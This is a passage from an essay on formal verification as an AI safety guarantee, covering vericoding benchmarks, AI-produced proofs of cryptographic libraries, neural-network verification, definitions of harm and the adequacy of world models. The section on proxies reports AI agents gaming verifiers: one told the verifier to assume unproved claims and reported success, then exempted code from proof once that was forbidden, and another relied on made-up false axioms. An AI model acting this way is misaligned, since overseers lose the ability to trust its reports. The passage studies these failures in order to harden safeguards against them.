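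In the equivalent task for software, called vericoding, an AI receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications in three languages: Dafny, Lean and Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust. Dafny and Verus pass most of the logical work to automatic solvers, while Lean leaves more of it to whoever writes the proof.

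Nine models usually had five attempts each at a task and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts. Counting every task that at least one model solved, they solved 82 per cent of the Dafny tasks, 44 per cent of the Verus tasks and 27 per cent of the Lean tasks. The best single model solved 68, 31 and 18 per cent.

On DafnyBench, an older test, the AI is given an existing program and only has to supply the hints that the verifier needs. The best score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025. By June 2026, a system that repeatedly repairs its work in response to the verifier's error messages had reached 92.7 per cent (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026, *AxDafny*).

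Most of these tasks involve one short function, but real software consists of many parts that depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could verify 43 entire code repositories in Lean. Most were adapted from Python software. The others came from existing verification projects, on subjects ranging from data structures to blockchain protocols. The 43 repositories had 2,705 specifications in total. An agent had 90 minutes to write the code for a repository and prove that it met all its specifications.

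The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications, but it proved every specification in only 27 of the 43 repositories. The second figure matters more to a regulator, because a single unproved specification may hide a bug that an attacker could exploit. The failures clustered in the hardest repositories, where the agent never found a few general facts on which many proofs depended. If the failures had been spread at random, a repository with the average 63 specifications would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of having every one proved.

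The score will probably rise, because stronger models have since come out and Ye and colleagues think the weaker agents partly ran out of time. Their benchmark mostly leaves out concurrent software, in which several processes run at once and can interfere with each other. This is an important gap for anyone who hopes to verify a data centre, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) criticises the usual tests for Coq, another proof language, for the same omission.

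### Verifying software that people use

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. The library's developers had reported that verifying it took three people five months. CryptoProver produced an independent proof in 11.4 hours for $467 in model fees, without changing the executable code. It also verified a second widely used library that nobody had verified before.

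The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. CryptoProver received the library's top-level guarantees to its users and a collection of trusted mathematical facts, and it had to fill in everything between them. The original team probably spent part of its five months working out what to guarantee. Even if that took most of the time, the AI would still have saved an enormous amount of time on the proof itself.

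Tobias Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents write the software as well as the proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes the resulting 77,700 lines of code, which include encryption, secure connections and a messaging client. A verifier confirmed 49,280 separate claims about the code. For one encryption scheme, Philipp needed about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable job. From this he estimates that supervision costs fell by a factor of 20 to 40, though he warns that a single comparison is only illustrative.

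The verifier confirmed that a few components, such as the AES encryption standard, compute the right function. For most of the others, it confirmed only that the code never crashes in certain ways, such as by reading outside its allotted memory. HACMS needed that kind of guarantee too, and it blocks many attacks, but a program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing.

### Proofs about neural networks

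None of these proofs concerns the neural network that wrote the code. Proving something about a network directly is much harder.

Suppose an input x can take any value from 0 to 1. Two neurons each output x, and the network subtracts one from the other, so the result is always 0. But a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range, 0 to 1, can prove only that the result lies between −1 and 1. In a deep network, the bounds tend to get looser with each layer until they are too wide to be useful.

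A verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into cases. The ReLU, the most common simple type of neuron, passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But 300 such neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns of on and off, which is too many to check one by one.

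*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) was an early success in verifying networks of that size. It studied networks for ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. The paper proved, for example, that one network always advises a sharp right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical verifiers succeed by ruling out huge groups of patterns at once.

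Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. The networks in an annual competition reached about 138 million parameters (Brix et al., 2023, *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*). But for the largest networks, verifiers usually have to prove only that a tiny change to one particular picture won't change the label the network gives it. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition. Faster computers alone would not be enough to verify that such a model is safe, because nobody has written down a property of a language model's internals that would rule out catastrophic advice.

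Neural certificates, the trained equivalents of the pressure tank's function B, have a different limit, which is that they become much harder to check as the number of quantities describing the system grows. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, trained a controller together with a certificate that it would probably reach its goal and avoid danger. Their test problems were small, such as keeping a pendulum upright. To check the certificate, a verifier lays a grid of points over the possible states and shows that nothing can go wrong between neighbouring points. With 1,000 points for each quantity, a pendulum described by its angle and speed needs a million points. A system with ten quantities would need 10³⁰, and a power grid has thousands of quantities. Better methods use fewer points where the function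 is smooth, but they don't remove the basic difficulty.

Developers can avoid verifying the large model in two ways. They can verify a small controller that takes over when necessary, like the backup in ARIA's gatekeeper, or they can verify each output, such as a schedule for power stations. The work of verifying a schedule depends on the size of the schedule and the grid model, not on the size of the model that proposed it. The proofs about Signal's library work the same way, since they didn't involve analyzing Claude's internals.

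Checking an AI's outputs is by far the more promising route, but it works only for outputs whose effects someone can state and check. That includes a program or a schedule, but not a conversation with a depressed teenager or advice to a minister. Outputs that each pass the check can also cause harm in combination, so the checker may have to consider the whole series.

### Why "no collision" is easier to write than "no catastrophe"

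In aviation, two aircraft have come dangerously close if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. A specification that forbids this up to time T fits on one line:

for every t from 0 to T:  ¬( h(t) < 500 ∧ v(t) < 100 )

Here h(t) and v(t) are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet at time t, ¬ means "not", and ∧ means "and". Instruments can measure both distances, and anyone can tell from the record exactly when a violation occurred.

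The specification "The AI causes no catastrophic harm" has none of these advantages. Its author has to decide what counts as harm, to whom and over how many years. Harm can also come from events that share no physical quantity, such as a blackout, a bank run or a new virus. ARIA's sample specification leaves the modeller to define "harmed".

The most careful attempt at a definition comes from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Each person has a utility u, a number for how good an outcome is for them, and a default level d, which they could reasonably expect. An action x harms the person if it leads to an outcome o and

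1. u(o) is below d, and
2. there are an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

The default separates harming someone from failing to help them. If an AI keeps £100 that it had no obligation to give you, you are no worse off than under your default, so it has not harmed you.

The second condition needs a precise definition of "caused", and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use one that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. Suppose an AI opens a circuit breaker and cuts off a hospital, and a patient dies. If the AI had done nothing, a faulty relay would have opened the same breaker a second later. Under ARIA's formula, this counts as harmless, because the patient would have died anyway. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern would hold fixed the fact that the relay never opened the breaker, then ask what would have happened without the AI's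 action. The patient would have lived, so the AI caused the death, and most people and most courts would probably agree.

A certificate could use this definition only if someone supplied utilities, defaults and a causal model for everyone affected. The defaults are moral choices. For example, a medical AI might give a patient one more year of life when the standard treatment would have given her three. It has harmed her if her default is standard care, but not if her default is no treatment.

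A second paper by the same three authors, *Quantifying Harm* (2023), considers how to add up harm across many people. It shows that the obvious method, multiplying each person's harm by its probability and summing the results, can give unacceptable answers. By that method, a certain death for one named person is no worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of a million people. Many people would strongly object to treating the two alike.

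### What "doing nothing" would mean

Comparing an AI's behaviour with inaction can also set too low a standard. When an AI is already running a power grid, doing nothing for an hour might black out the whole country. Almost any behaviour looks good compared with that, so a clumsy controller would pass easily.

Over longer periods the test can become impossible to pass. Suppose a perfectly good controller makes electricity slightly cheaper in the evening. Some people stay at home ten minutes longer, the traffic changes, and within a few months someone dies in a road accident that would not have happened otherwise. Others survive who would have died, but under ARIA's formula their survival does not offset the death. In a large country, nearly every simulated future would contain at least one such death, so the formula would put the probability of harm close to 1.

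Nobody would blame the controller for the accident, and the modeller would presumably leave such chains of events out of the world model or stop the comparison after a few days. But then whether the system passes depends largely on the cut-off. The cut-off could also exclude slow harms that people care about, such as a gradual loss of human skill in running the grid.

A better baseline might be what a competent human operator would do. This makes sense for a grid, where there are operators to observe, but less sense for tasks no human has done before, and a superhuman model would eventually do many of those.

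### Proxies, and agents that exploit them

When people can't write down what they want, they write down something measurable that usually goes with it. Such a proxy can work well until someone optimises for it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) considered systems that may choose any strategy, including random ones. They proved that unless the proxy is trivial or equivalent to the true goal, some change of strategy improves the proxy score but makes the true outcome worse.

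AI agents can also cheat when their work is formally verified. One of Philipp's agents could not prove some of its claims, so it inserted a command that tells the verifier to assume them, and reported success. After Philipp forbade the command, the agent achieved much the same thing by marking parts of the code as exempt from proof. Of the specifications that the best agent left unfinished in the Vero tests, the grader rejected 14 per cent because the agent had tried to cheat.

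An early version of CryptoProver reported proving 97.1 per cent of the cryptographic library. A manual audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms the agent had made up, and all but one of those axioms were false. Another five broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The agent broke the rules that existed only in its written instructions, but for all 451 rounds it kept to the one rule the software enforced automatically, a ban on changing the specification.

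Sun and colleagues then turned the remaining rules into automatic checks that compare the axioms and specifications before and after each round. Starting afresh, the same model found correct versions of all 11 properties for $45. This is good news for the gatekeeper plan because it shows that engineers can largely stop an AI from cheating on the proof. A small checker already rejects false steps, and further checks can keep the AI from changing the axioms or specifications, though they don't help if those were wrong from the beginning.

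### The whole system and its parts

A specification can also be correct for every component and still miss a failure of the whole system. Philipp's agents wrote software for SSH, a standard for logging in to remote computers securely. SSH requires both sides to derive a secret key from several pieces of data in a fixed order, but their code swapped two of them. The verifier accepted the code because it checked for run-time errors within each unit, and no one had specified the logic of the protocol. The opening exchange with another computer appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed because the other side had derived a different key.

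Testing against independent software exposed this mistake in seconds. A similar mistake in an AI deployment could take longer to find and do more damage. For example, two certified controllers might each keep the voltage in their own region within limits, yet react to each other in a way that makes power swing back and forth between the regions. So the specification has to cover the operators, other AI systems and anyone who might want to interfere, as well as the AI itself and the hardware and software around it.

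A specification with a wider boundary, such as "the lights stay on in every hospital", is easier for the public to understand and debate than a list of voltage limits. But its proof depends on a much larger world model.

### How often specifications miss the intent

The computer scientist Shuvendu Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4 and another expects 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. A formal specification removes the ambiguity, but only the user can say whether it matches what they meant, because there is no independent reference to check it against.

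Lahiri suggests measuring whether a specification is sound, meaning it accepts correct results, and complete, meaning it rejects wrong ones. Researchers can estimate both from worked examples by checking whether the specification accepts each correct output and rejects altered versions of it.

In one case, the AI model GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated the specification as strong, but a program that always returns an empty result would satisfy it. The automated test caught this flaw, and replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed it.

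Errors of this sort are common in the research literature. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a collection of 161 verified-programming problems in Lean. The agents judged 80 of its human-written reference specifications to be wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier automated check, from *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), had flagged only 18 entries.

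*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating verified code and tested it on simple programming problems. On one set of problems, the verifier Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the generated programs. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what their output should be, so Dafny had little to prove beyond that the code was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9 per cent contained such a statement tied to a separate specification.

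They then tested a stricter system of their own, in which an AI must write a specification and the proof must refer to it. Between 11 and 15 per cent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. The most obvious cause is a weak or mistaken specification, though some failures may come from faulty tests or from translation into another programming language.

| Study | Who wrote the specifications | What was wrong |
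|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | People and AI, with AI translations between languages | In a hand-checked sample of solved tasks, about 9 per cent were too weak and another 15 per cent badly translated |
| Sosso and colleagues | People | 80 of 161 arguably wrong |
| Vempaty and colleagues, earlier method | Mostly nobody | 94.7 per cent of accepted programs promised nothing about their output |
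| Vempaty and colleagues, stricter system | AI | 11 to 15 per cent of verified programs failed hidden tests |
| Philipp | AI, with human review | An encryption routine worked for only one of several security levels |

These figures measure different things, so they cannot be combined into a single error rate. They also provide little evidence that people write better specifications than AI does. In the CLEVER audit, Claude produced an arguably valid specification for nearly 99 per cent of the problems, although the agents themselves made most of the judgements about validity and the researchers only inspected them.

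A specification for a frontier AI system would get far more scrutiny than one for a benchmark problem, but it would also be far harder to write. Every example in the table concerns a function or protocol whose purpose a programmer can explain in a few sentences. Lahiri lists the question of what a formal promise would mean for a machine-learning pipeline among the open problems.

### Who sets the limit

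Even a perfect definition of harm needs a limit on how probable that harm may be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has set such limits for decades. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is generally intolerable for members of the public who have it imposed on them, and that a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable.

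ARIA's sample limit is also 1 in 10,000, but it applies to the chance that anyone comes to harm, while the British figure applies to each person separately. If a million people each faced the "broadly acceptable" risk of 1 in a million, the chance of at least one death in a year would be about 63 per cent, more than 6,000 times ARIA's limit. A government that took a limit meant for each person and applied it to the chance of any harm could ban nearly everything, and the opposite mistake could permit far too much.

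The Health and Safety Executive regulates activities with a long accident record, and it answers to one country's parliament. Those deciding whether to resume frontier training would have no record of AI catastrophes from which to judge whether a risk limit is realistic, and people in countries with no say in the decision would share the risk. Engineers can explain what a risk limit implies, but they have no special authority to choose it.

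### What people would still have to read

Software verifiers have advanced faster than any other component of a guarantee, and their fastest progress has been in searching for proofs. Verifiers for neural networks have also advanced, but much less relative to the size of the models. Specifications of harm to people are still studied mostly by philosophers and a few computer scientists.

Proofs that take little human effort to produce change what an auditor needs to read. In the seL4 project, people wrote the proof line by line. With CryptoProver, they could ignore the proof and concentrate on the top-level guarantees, the list of axioms and the code that the verifier skipped. This leaves much less to read, but each line matters more, since a single false axiom can make any number of false claims provable.

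AI can help with some of this reading. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or contradicts another, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such a proof cannot show that a consistent specification describes the wrong behaviour. The most practical method so far for finding that kind of error is to show people concrete cases and ask whether they approve. In a study that Lahiri describes, 15 professional developers used a tool that picked out cases where plausible programs would behave differently. The share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent.

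The developers could answer because they only had to judge whether the second of two short lists was the right result. To audit a specification of catastrophic harm this way, people would have to judge whole simulated histories of a power grid or a data centre, and they would need some reason to believe the simulation included everything important.

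## What happens to a guarantee when the world model is wrong?

A proof cannot give them that reason, because nothing in it relates the world model to the world. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the description may not match the product people use. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce mistakes in proofs, but not to close this gap.

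Let S be the AI system, M the world model, W the real world and δ the proven limit on the probability of harm. The certificate establishes that

P_M( harm | S ) ≤ δ.

A regulator wants the same limit to hold in W. To get there, someone has to add a premise:

P_W( harm | S ) ≤ P_M( harm | S ).

Applying the guarantee to the real world requires assuming that the system is no more likely to do harm in reality than in the model. The adequacy problem is how to justify this assumption. The assumption is a claim about the world, so a checker cannot confirm it. People have to support it with measurements, experiments and expert knowledge.

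A guarantee can still hold when the world model is wrong in some details. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system at the required precision. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for calculating how electrons behave in an atom. A model of a power grid could be quite wrong about electricity prices and still be adequate for a proof about blackouts. It could also overstate the risk of blackouts, because the proof's premise fails only if the model understates that risk.

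### How much risk the proof leaves

Ord and colleagues were interested in disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. They argue that an expert who calculates such a probability has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

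The expert's report contains only P(X | A). For a certificate, A requires that the world model is adequate, that the specification captures the harm people care about, and that the checker works. In that case the risk is at most δ. In every other case it could be as high as 1. So

P(X) ≤ δ + P(model wrong) + P(specification wrong) + P(checker wrong).

Suppose a developer proves that the risk is at most one in a million, but independent experts think there is a 5 per cent chance that the world model leaves out an important route to harm. Even with a perfect specification and checker, the evidence can't support a limit on the overall risk below about 5 per cent. If the developer worked for another year and proved a limit of one in a billion, the overall limit would fall from 5.0001 per cent to 5.0000001 per cent.

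The 5 per cent is a ceiling, because a system can behave well even if its world model is wrong. If the missing route led to harm in only one case in 100, the risk would be about 1 in 2,000, which is still 500 times the proven figure. But the one in 100 would be hard to justify, because nobody has identified the route.

Ord and colleagues give an example with smaller doubts, in which a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher.

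They divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: an adequate background theory (T), an adequate model derived from it (M), and correct calculations (C). If mistakes in calculation are independent of the other two, then

P(A) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C).

Machine-checked proof mainly improves P(C). This helps because people often make mistakes in calculations. The hospital studies that Ord and colleagues reviewed imply that staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results were flawed. A proof checker would catch most errors of this kind.

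Developers have no comparable tool for the other two factors. Journal retraction rates offer one rough guide. A statistical model of biomedical publishing suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. A world model of a data centre would contain many more assumptions than an ordinary paper, though a regulator would presumably examine it much more closely.

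### The pressure tank with the wrong number

Small errors in a model can make a large difference to the risk. In the example of the pressure tank, the pressure rose each minute with probability 0.4, and the certificate limited the chance of a burst to about 0.03 per cent. If the true probability of an upward step is p, and p is less than one half, the chance that the tank ever bursts is

( p / (1 − p) )²⁰.

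| True probability of an upward step | Chance that the tank bursts | Multiple of the certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.03% | 1 |
| 0.42 | 0.16% | 5 |
| 0.45 | 1.8% | 60 |
| 0.48 | 20% | 670 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 3,300 |

At 0.5, the pressure moves up and down with no tendency to fall, and a random walk like this eventually reaches every level. The certificate remains valid in every row of the table.

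An engineer could find these errors by watching the tank. In a day of 1,440 minutes, the model predicts about 576 upward steps. If the true probability were 0.45, there would be about 648, which is too many to attribute to chance.

But a wrong model can still predict the correct average. Suppose a cooling pump fails in a random 10 per cent of hours, and during those hours the pressure rises with probability 0.9 each minute. In the other hours, it rises with probability 0.344. Over the long run, 40 per cent of the steps are upward, as the model predicts. But if the pump fails in the first hour, the pressure would rise by about 48 units, and the tank bursts at 20. The risk is therefore at least about 10 per cent, more than 300 times the certified bound. The certificate is valid only if the chance of an upward step is at most 0.4 in every minute, and an engineer who only counted the steps would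 not notice that this condition had failed.

### Errors over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest taking doubts about the world model into account when interpreting a proof. They give a simple formula in a footnote. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps. Then the system should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

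(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is the probability that the model is right at every step.

For 99 per cent confidence over a million steps, (1 − ε)^1,000,000 must be at least 0.99, so ε can be no more than about one in 100 million. A grid controller that made one decision a second would take a million steps in less than 12 days. If ε were one in a million, the guaranteed chance of meeting the specification over that period would be only 37 per cent.

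Even if the controller were certified for only a day, or 86,400 seconds, ε would still have to be below about one in nine million for 99 per cent confidence.

The formula is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as a violation of the specification, while most errors would probably be harmless. It also suits random errors better than a mechanism the modeller left out. An omitted mechanism is missing at every step, so the doubt doesn't multiply with each step, and the single term P(model wrong) describes it better.

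### Why the error rate depends on the AI

Engineers would probably estimate ε from past records, most of which date from when people were in charge. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that engineers have no method for predicting its reliability in one environment from tests in another. A capable AI can bring about states of the world that rarely or never occurred under human operators, so the error rate estimated from past records may not apply.

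Suppose the model of a power grid omits that one old cable overheats under heavy load. Human operators loaded the cable heavily in only one hour in 10,000, so the model looks nearly always right when checked against their records. But in the model, the cable has spare capacity that costs nothing to use. A controller trained to reduce costs may well load the cable heavily every evening, and the model would be wrong each time.

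A controller can exploit errors in the world model without being malicious or knowing that the model is wrong. It searches for actions that look good in the model, and some of them look good only because the model is wrong about them. A strong optimiser is more likely to find these actions than a weak one that tries only familiar actions and so mostly stays where the model is reliable. Skalse and colleagues proved a similar result about measurable proxies for what people want, and here the world model acts as the proxy.

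Searching for a system that can pass the checker creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 controllers. Ten are safe and pass, and one in 1,000 of the rest passes because of an error in the world model. About ten unsafe controllers therefore also pass, so about half of the certified controllers are unsafe, even though the model was wrong about very few of the controllers tried. The proportion depends on how rare safe controllers are, which nobody would know in advance. ARIA's gatekeeper plan would have repeated the search until a controller passed.

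### Testing the model takes a great many trials

A proof is attractive because it covers cases that nobody has tested, but it relies on a world model that someone still has to test, and those tests can't cover every case.

If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the 95 per cent upper limit on p to be the value at which this chance is only 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

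p ≈ 3 / n.

A developer would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. If one failure occurred, showing the one-in-10,000 rate would take about 47,000 trials.

Littlewood and Strigini studied this problem for aircraft, where regulators commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is then

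t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require first watching it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Other evidence could shorten the test, but it would have to be very strong. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

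They apply the same reasoning to development methods. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the first ten AI systems certified with a certain kind of world model were all safe, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance that the next one would be unsafe. This assumes the next system is similar to the others. A frontier model would probably be more capable than all of them, so the record would be even weaker evidence about it.

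It is difficult to run enough independent trials when the failure is a catastrophe. For a grid controller, a trial might be one day of operation. But 30,000 days is 82 years, and the operators would replace the controller and much of the grid long before then. They could run 1,000 copies in different regions, but if all the copies relied on the same mistaken assumption about extreme heat, they might all fail on the same day. Engineers would therefore learn much less from running 1,000 copies on one mild day than from 1,000 independent trials.

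Simulation can provide as many days of testing as anyone wants, but it tests the controller against the world model, whose accuracy is in doubt. Some harms also take years to appear, so nobody could say for years whether a trial had succeeded. For frontier training, one trial would be an entire run. Developers carry out few of these, and each run that sets a new record differs from all earlier ones in capability, which is the difference that matters most.

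Engineers can more easily test the model's everyday predictions, such as the voltage at a substation an hour from now. By checking millions of these, they could learn a lot about how well the model describes normal conditions, but the data may include hardly any dangerous ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. A system with 1,000 such faults would produce an error about every five years, usually from a fault that nobody had seen before.

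In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance about software for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem that qualified. The seL4 kernel may now come close, but few people would describe the effects of a frontier AI system as either small or well understood.

### Verified systems that failed at their assumptions

Researchers have found some direct evidence of where guarantees fail by looking for errors in systems that already had machine-checked proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent even if some crash or messages go astray. Programmers find such systems very hard to get right,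 so they are a natural use for formal proof.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, but none were in the protocols that the proofs covered, even though the team searched there for more than eight months. Among known bugs in mature systems without proofs, they found many in the protocols. This is impressive evidence for verification, because the proofs seem to have eliminated the kind of bug they were meant to.

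All 16 bugs were in the places where verified code met something unverified. They match the terms of the risk decomposition quite well:

- **The model of the surroundings: 11 bugs.** These were in the layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, and which did not behave as the proof assumed.
- **The specification: 2 bugs.** One was a missing requirement. IronFleet's specification did not say that the system must carry out each request exactly once.
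- **The verification tools: 3 bugs.** Two of these could cause the tools to accept incorrect programs.

The algorithm used in Chapar assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If the network delivered an old update twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data. A user might then see the reply to a message but not the message itself. If the network lost an update, users of the server it was sent to might never see it or any later update that depended on it.

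The faulty connecting parts were typically a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of what the systems relied on. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool for testing these parts that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Three prototypes are too few to estimate how often verified systems fail, but each had at least one false assumption, even though their world models only had to describe computers and networks.

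A more serious failure affected Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a secret key. In 2005, researchers published a proof that this exchange produces a strong key that an attacker cannot learn. Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) how to break the connection's security anyway.

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains the attack in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017). After the handshake, the phone encrypts each data packet using the key and a packet number. It must never use the same number twice with the same key, because an attacker can use two packets encrypted in the same way to recover their contents. The third message of the handshake makes the phone install the key and set the packet number to zero. An attacker blocks the phone's acknowledgement, so the access point sends the message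 again. The phone then reinstalls the key, resets the number to zero and starts reusing packet numbers with the same key.

The 2005 proof seems correct, because the attacker never learns the key from the handshake. Other proofs show that the encryption is secure as long as the packet numbers do not repeat. Apparently nobody had examined the handshake and the encryption together, and only the combination was insecure. Researchers have since modelled the two together, and that model reproduces the attack.

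An AI system's world model could contain a mistake in how its parts fit together, even if each part is accurate and has a valid proof. For example, one specialist might model a hospital and another the grid that supplies it. The hospital's proof might assume that power cuts last less than an hour, but the grid's proof doesn't ensure this.

### What the critics say is missing

The most detailed case against relying on such proofs is Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that formal verification is very unlikely to provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that software bugs would not make it fail, but the guarantee did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. According to an analysis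 he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, roughly half of which have failed. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Dickson describes the proponents as hoping for failure rates of zero, but under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, a guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. His central objection does not depend on this difference, since proving a limit of one in a million requires an adequate world model just as much as proving a limit of zero does.

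A world model can be wrong in several ways, and a regulator would have to look for each in a different place. Each kind of error has a counterpart in the pressure tank.

| What is wrong | Example in the tank | Would normal operation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter | The pressure rises with probability 0.45 instead of 0.4 | Yes, within about a day |
| A missing mechanism | A valve sticks once in 20 years, and the tank bursts | Probably not before it happens |
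| Human behaviour | An operator turns off the cooling to save money | Only if operators keep behaving as they did in the past |
| A physical attack | Someone feeds the monitor false readings | Not if the attacker waits |

Wrong parameters are the easiest to deal with, because more measurements reduce the uncertainty and a proof can allow for a range of values. But Dickson points out that the measurements may be infeasible. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that even perfect laws of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on the state of the human cells it meets.

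Missing mechanisms are harder because no one knows what to measure. In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a commenter gives the example of a program that sends an online database a series of apparently innocent requests, which happen to trigger an undiscovered bug. A programmer could prove that the program does what it should, but proving that it never harms another system would require knowing how every other system can go wrong.

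Steve Omohundro replied in the same discussion that scientists already have a complete account of the physics of everyday life, and that engineers have reliable models based on it. Another commenter answered that engineers usually use experiments to help choose approximations for each problem, and add safety margins for what they cannot model. Someone who knew only fundamental physics could not predict in practice how water freezes under high pressure. Both may be right, because the laws can be complete even if nobody can calculate what follows from them. A verifier would still need those calculations.

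The debate about DNA synthesis shows how much a guarantee depends on its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to come with safety proofs. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects would mean simulating an entire human body for years, whereas in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

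A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that one of the actual proposals only called for a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That would be far easier, because the machine would only have to compare each order with a list, and nobody would need to simulate a human body. But the proof would not cover a dangerous virus missing from the list, and an AI that could design new viruses would make the list less useful.

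People are also hard to model because they react to the system. If the modeller lists possible human actions without assigning probabilities, the proof does not depend on guesses about how likely each one is, but it still does not cover actions missing from the list. The modeller might include an operator who ignores an alarm but not one who disconnects it because it keeps going off. Allowing for everything a person could physically do would usually make the proof fail, as with the technician who might connect a data centre to the internet. Dickson's example of a chatbot that spreads misinformation is harder still, because the developer would not know whose minds to model.

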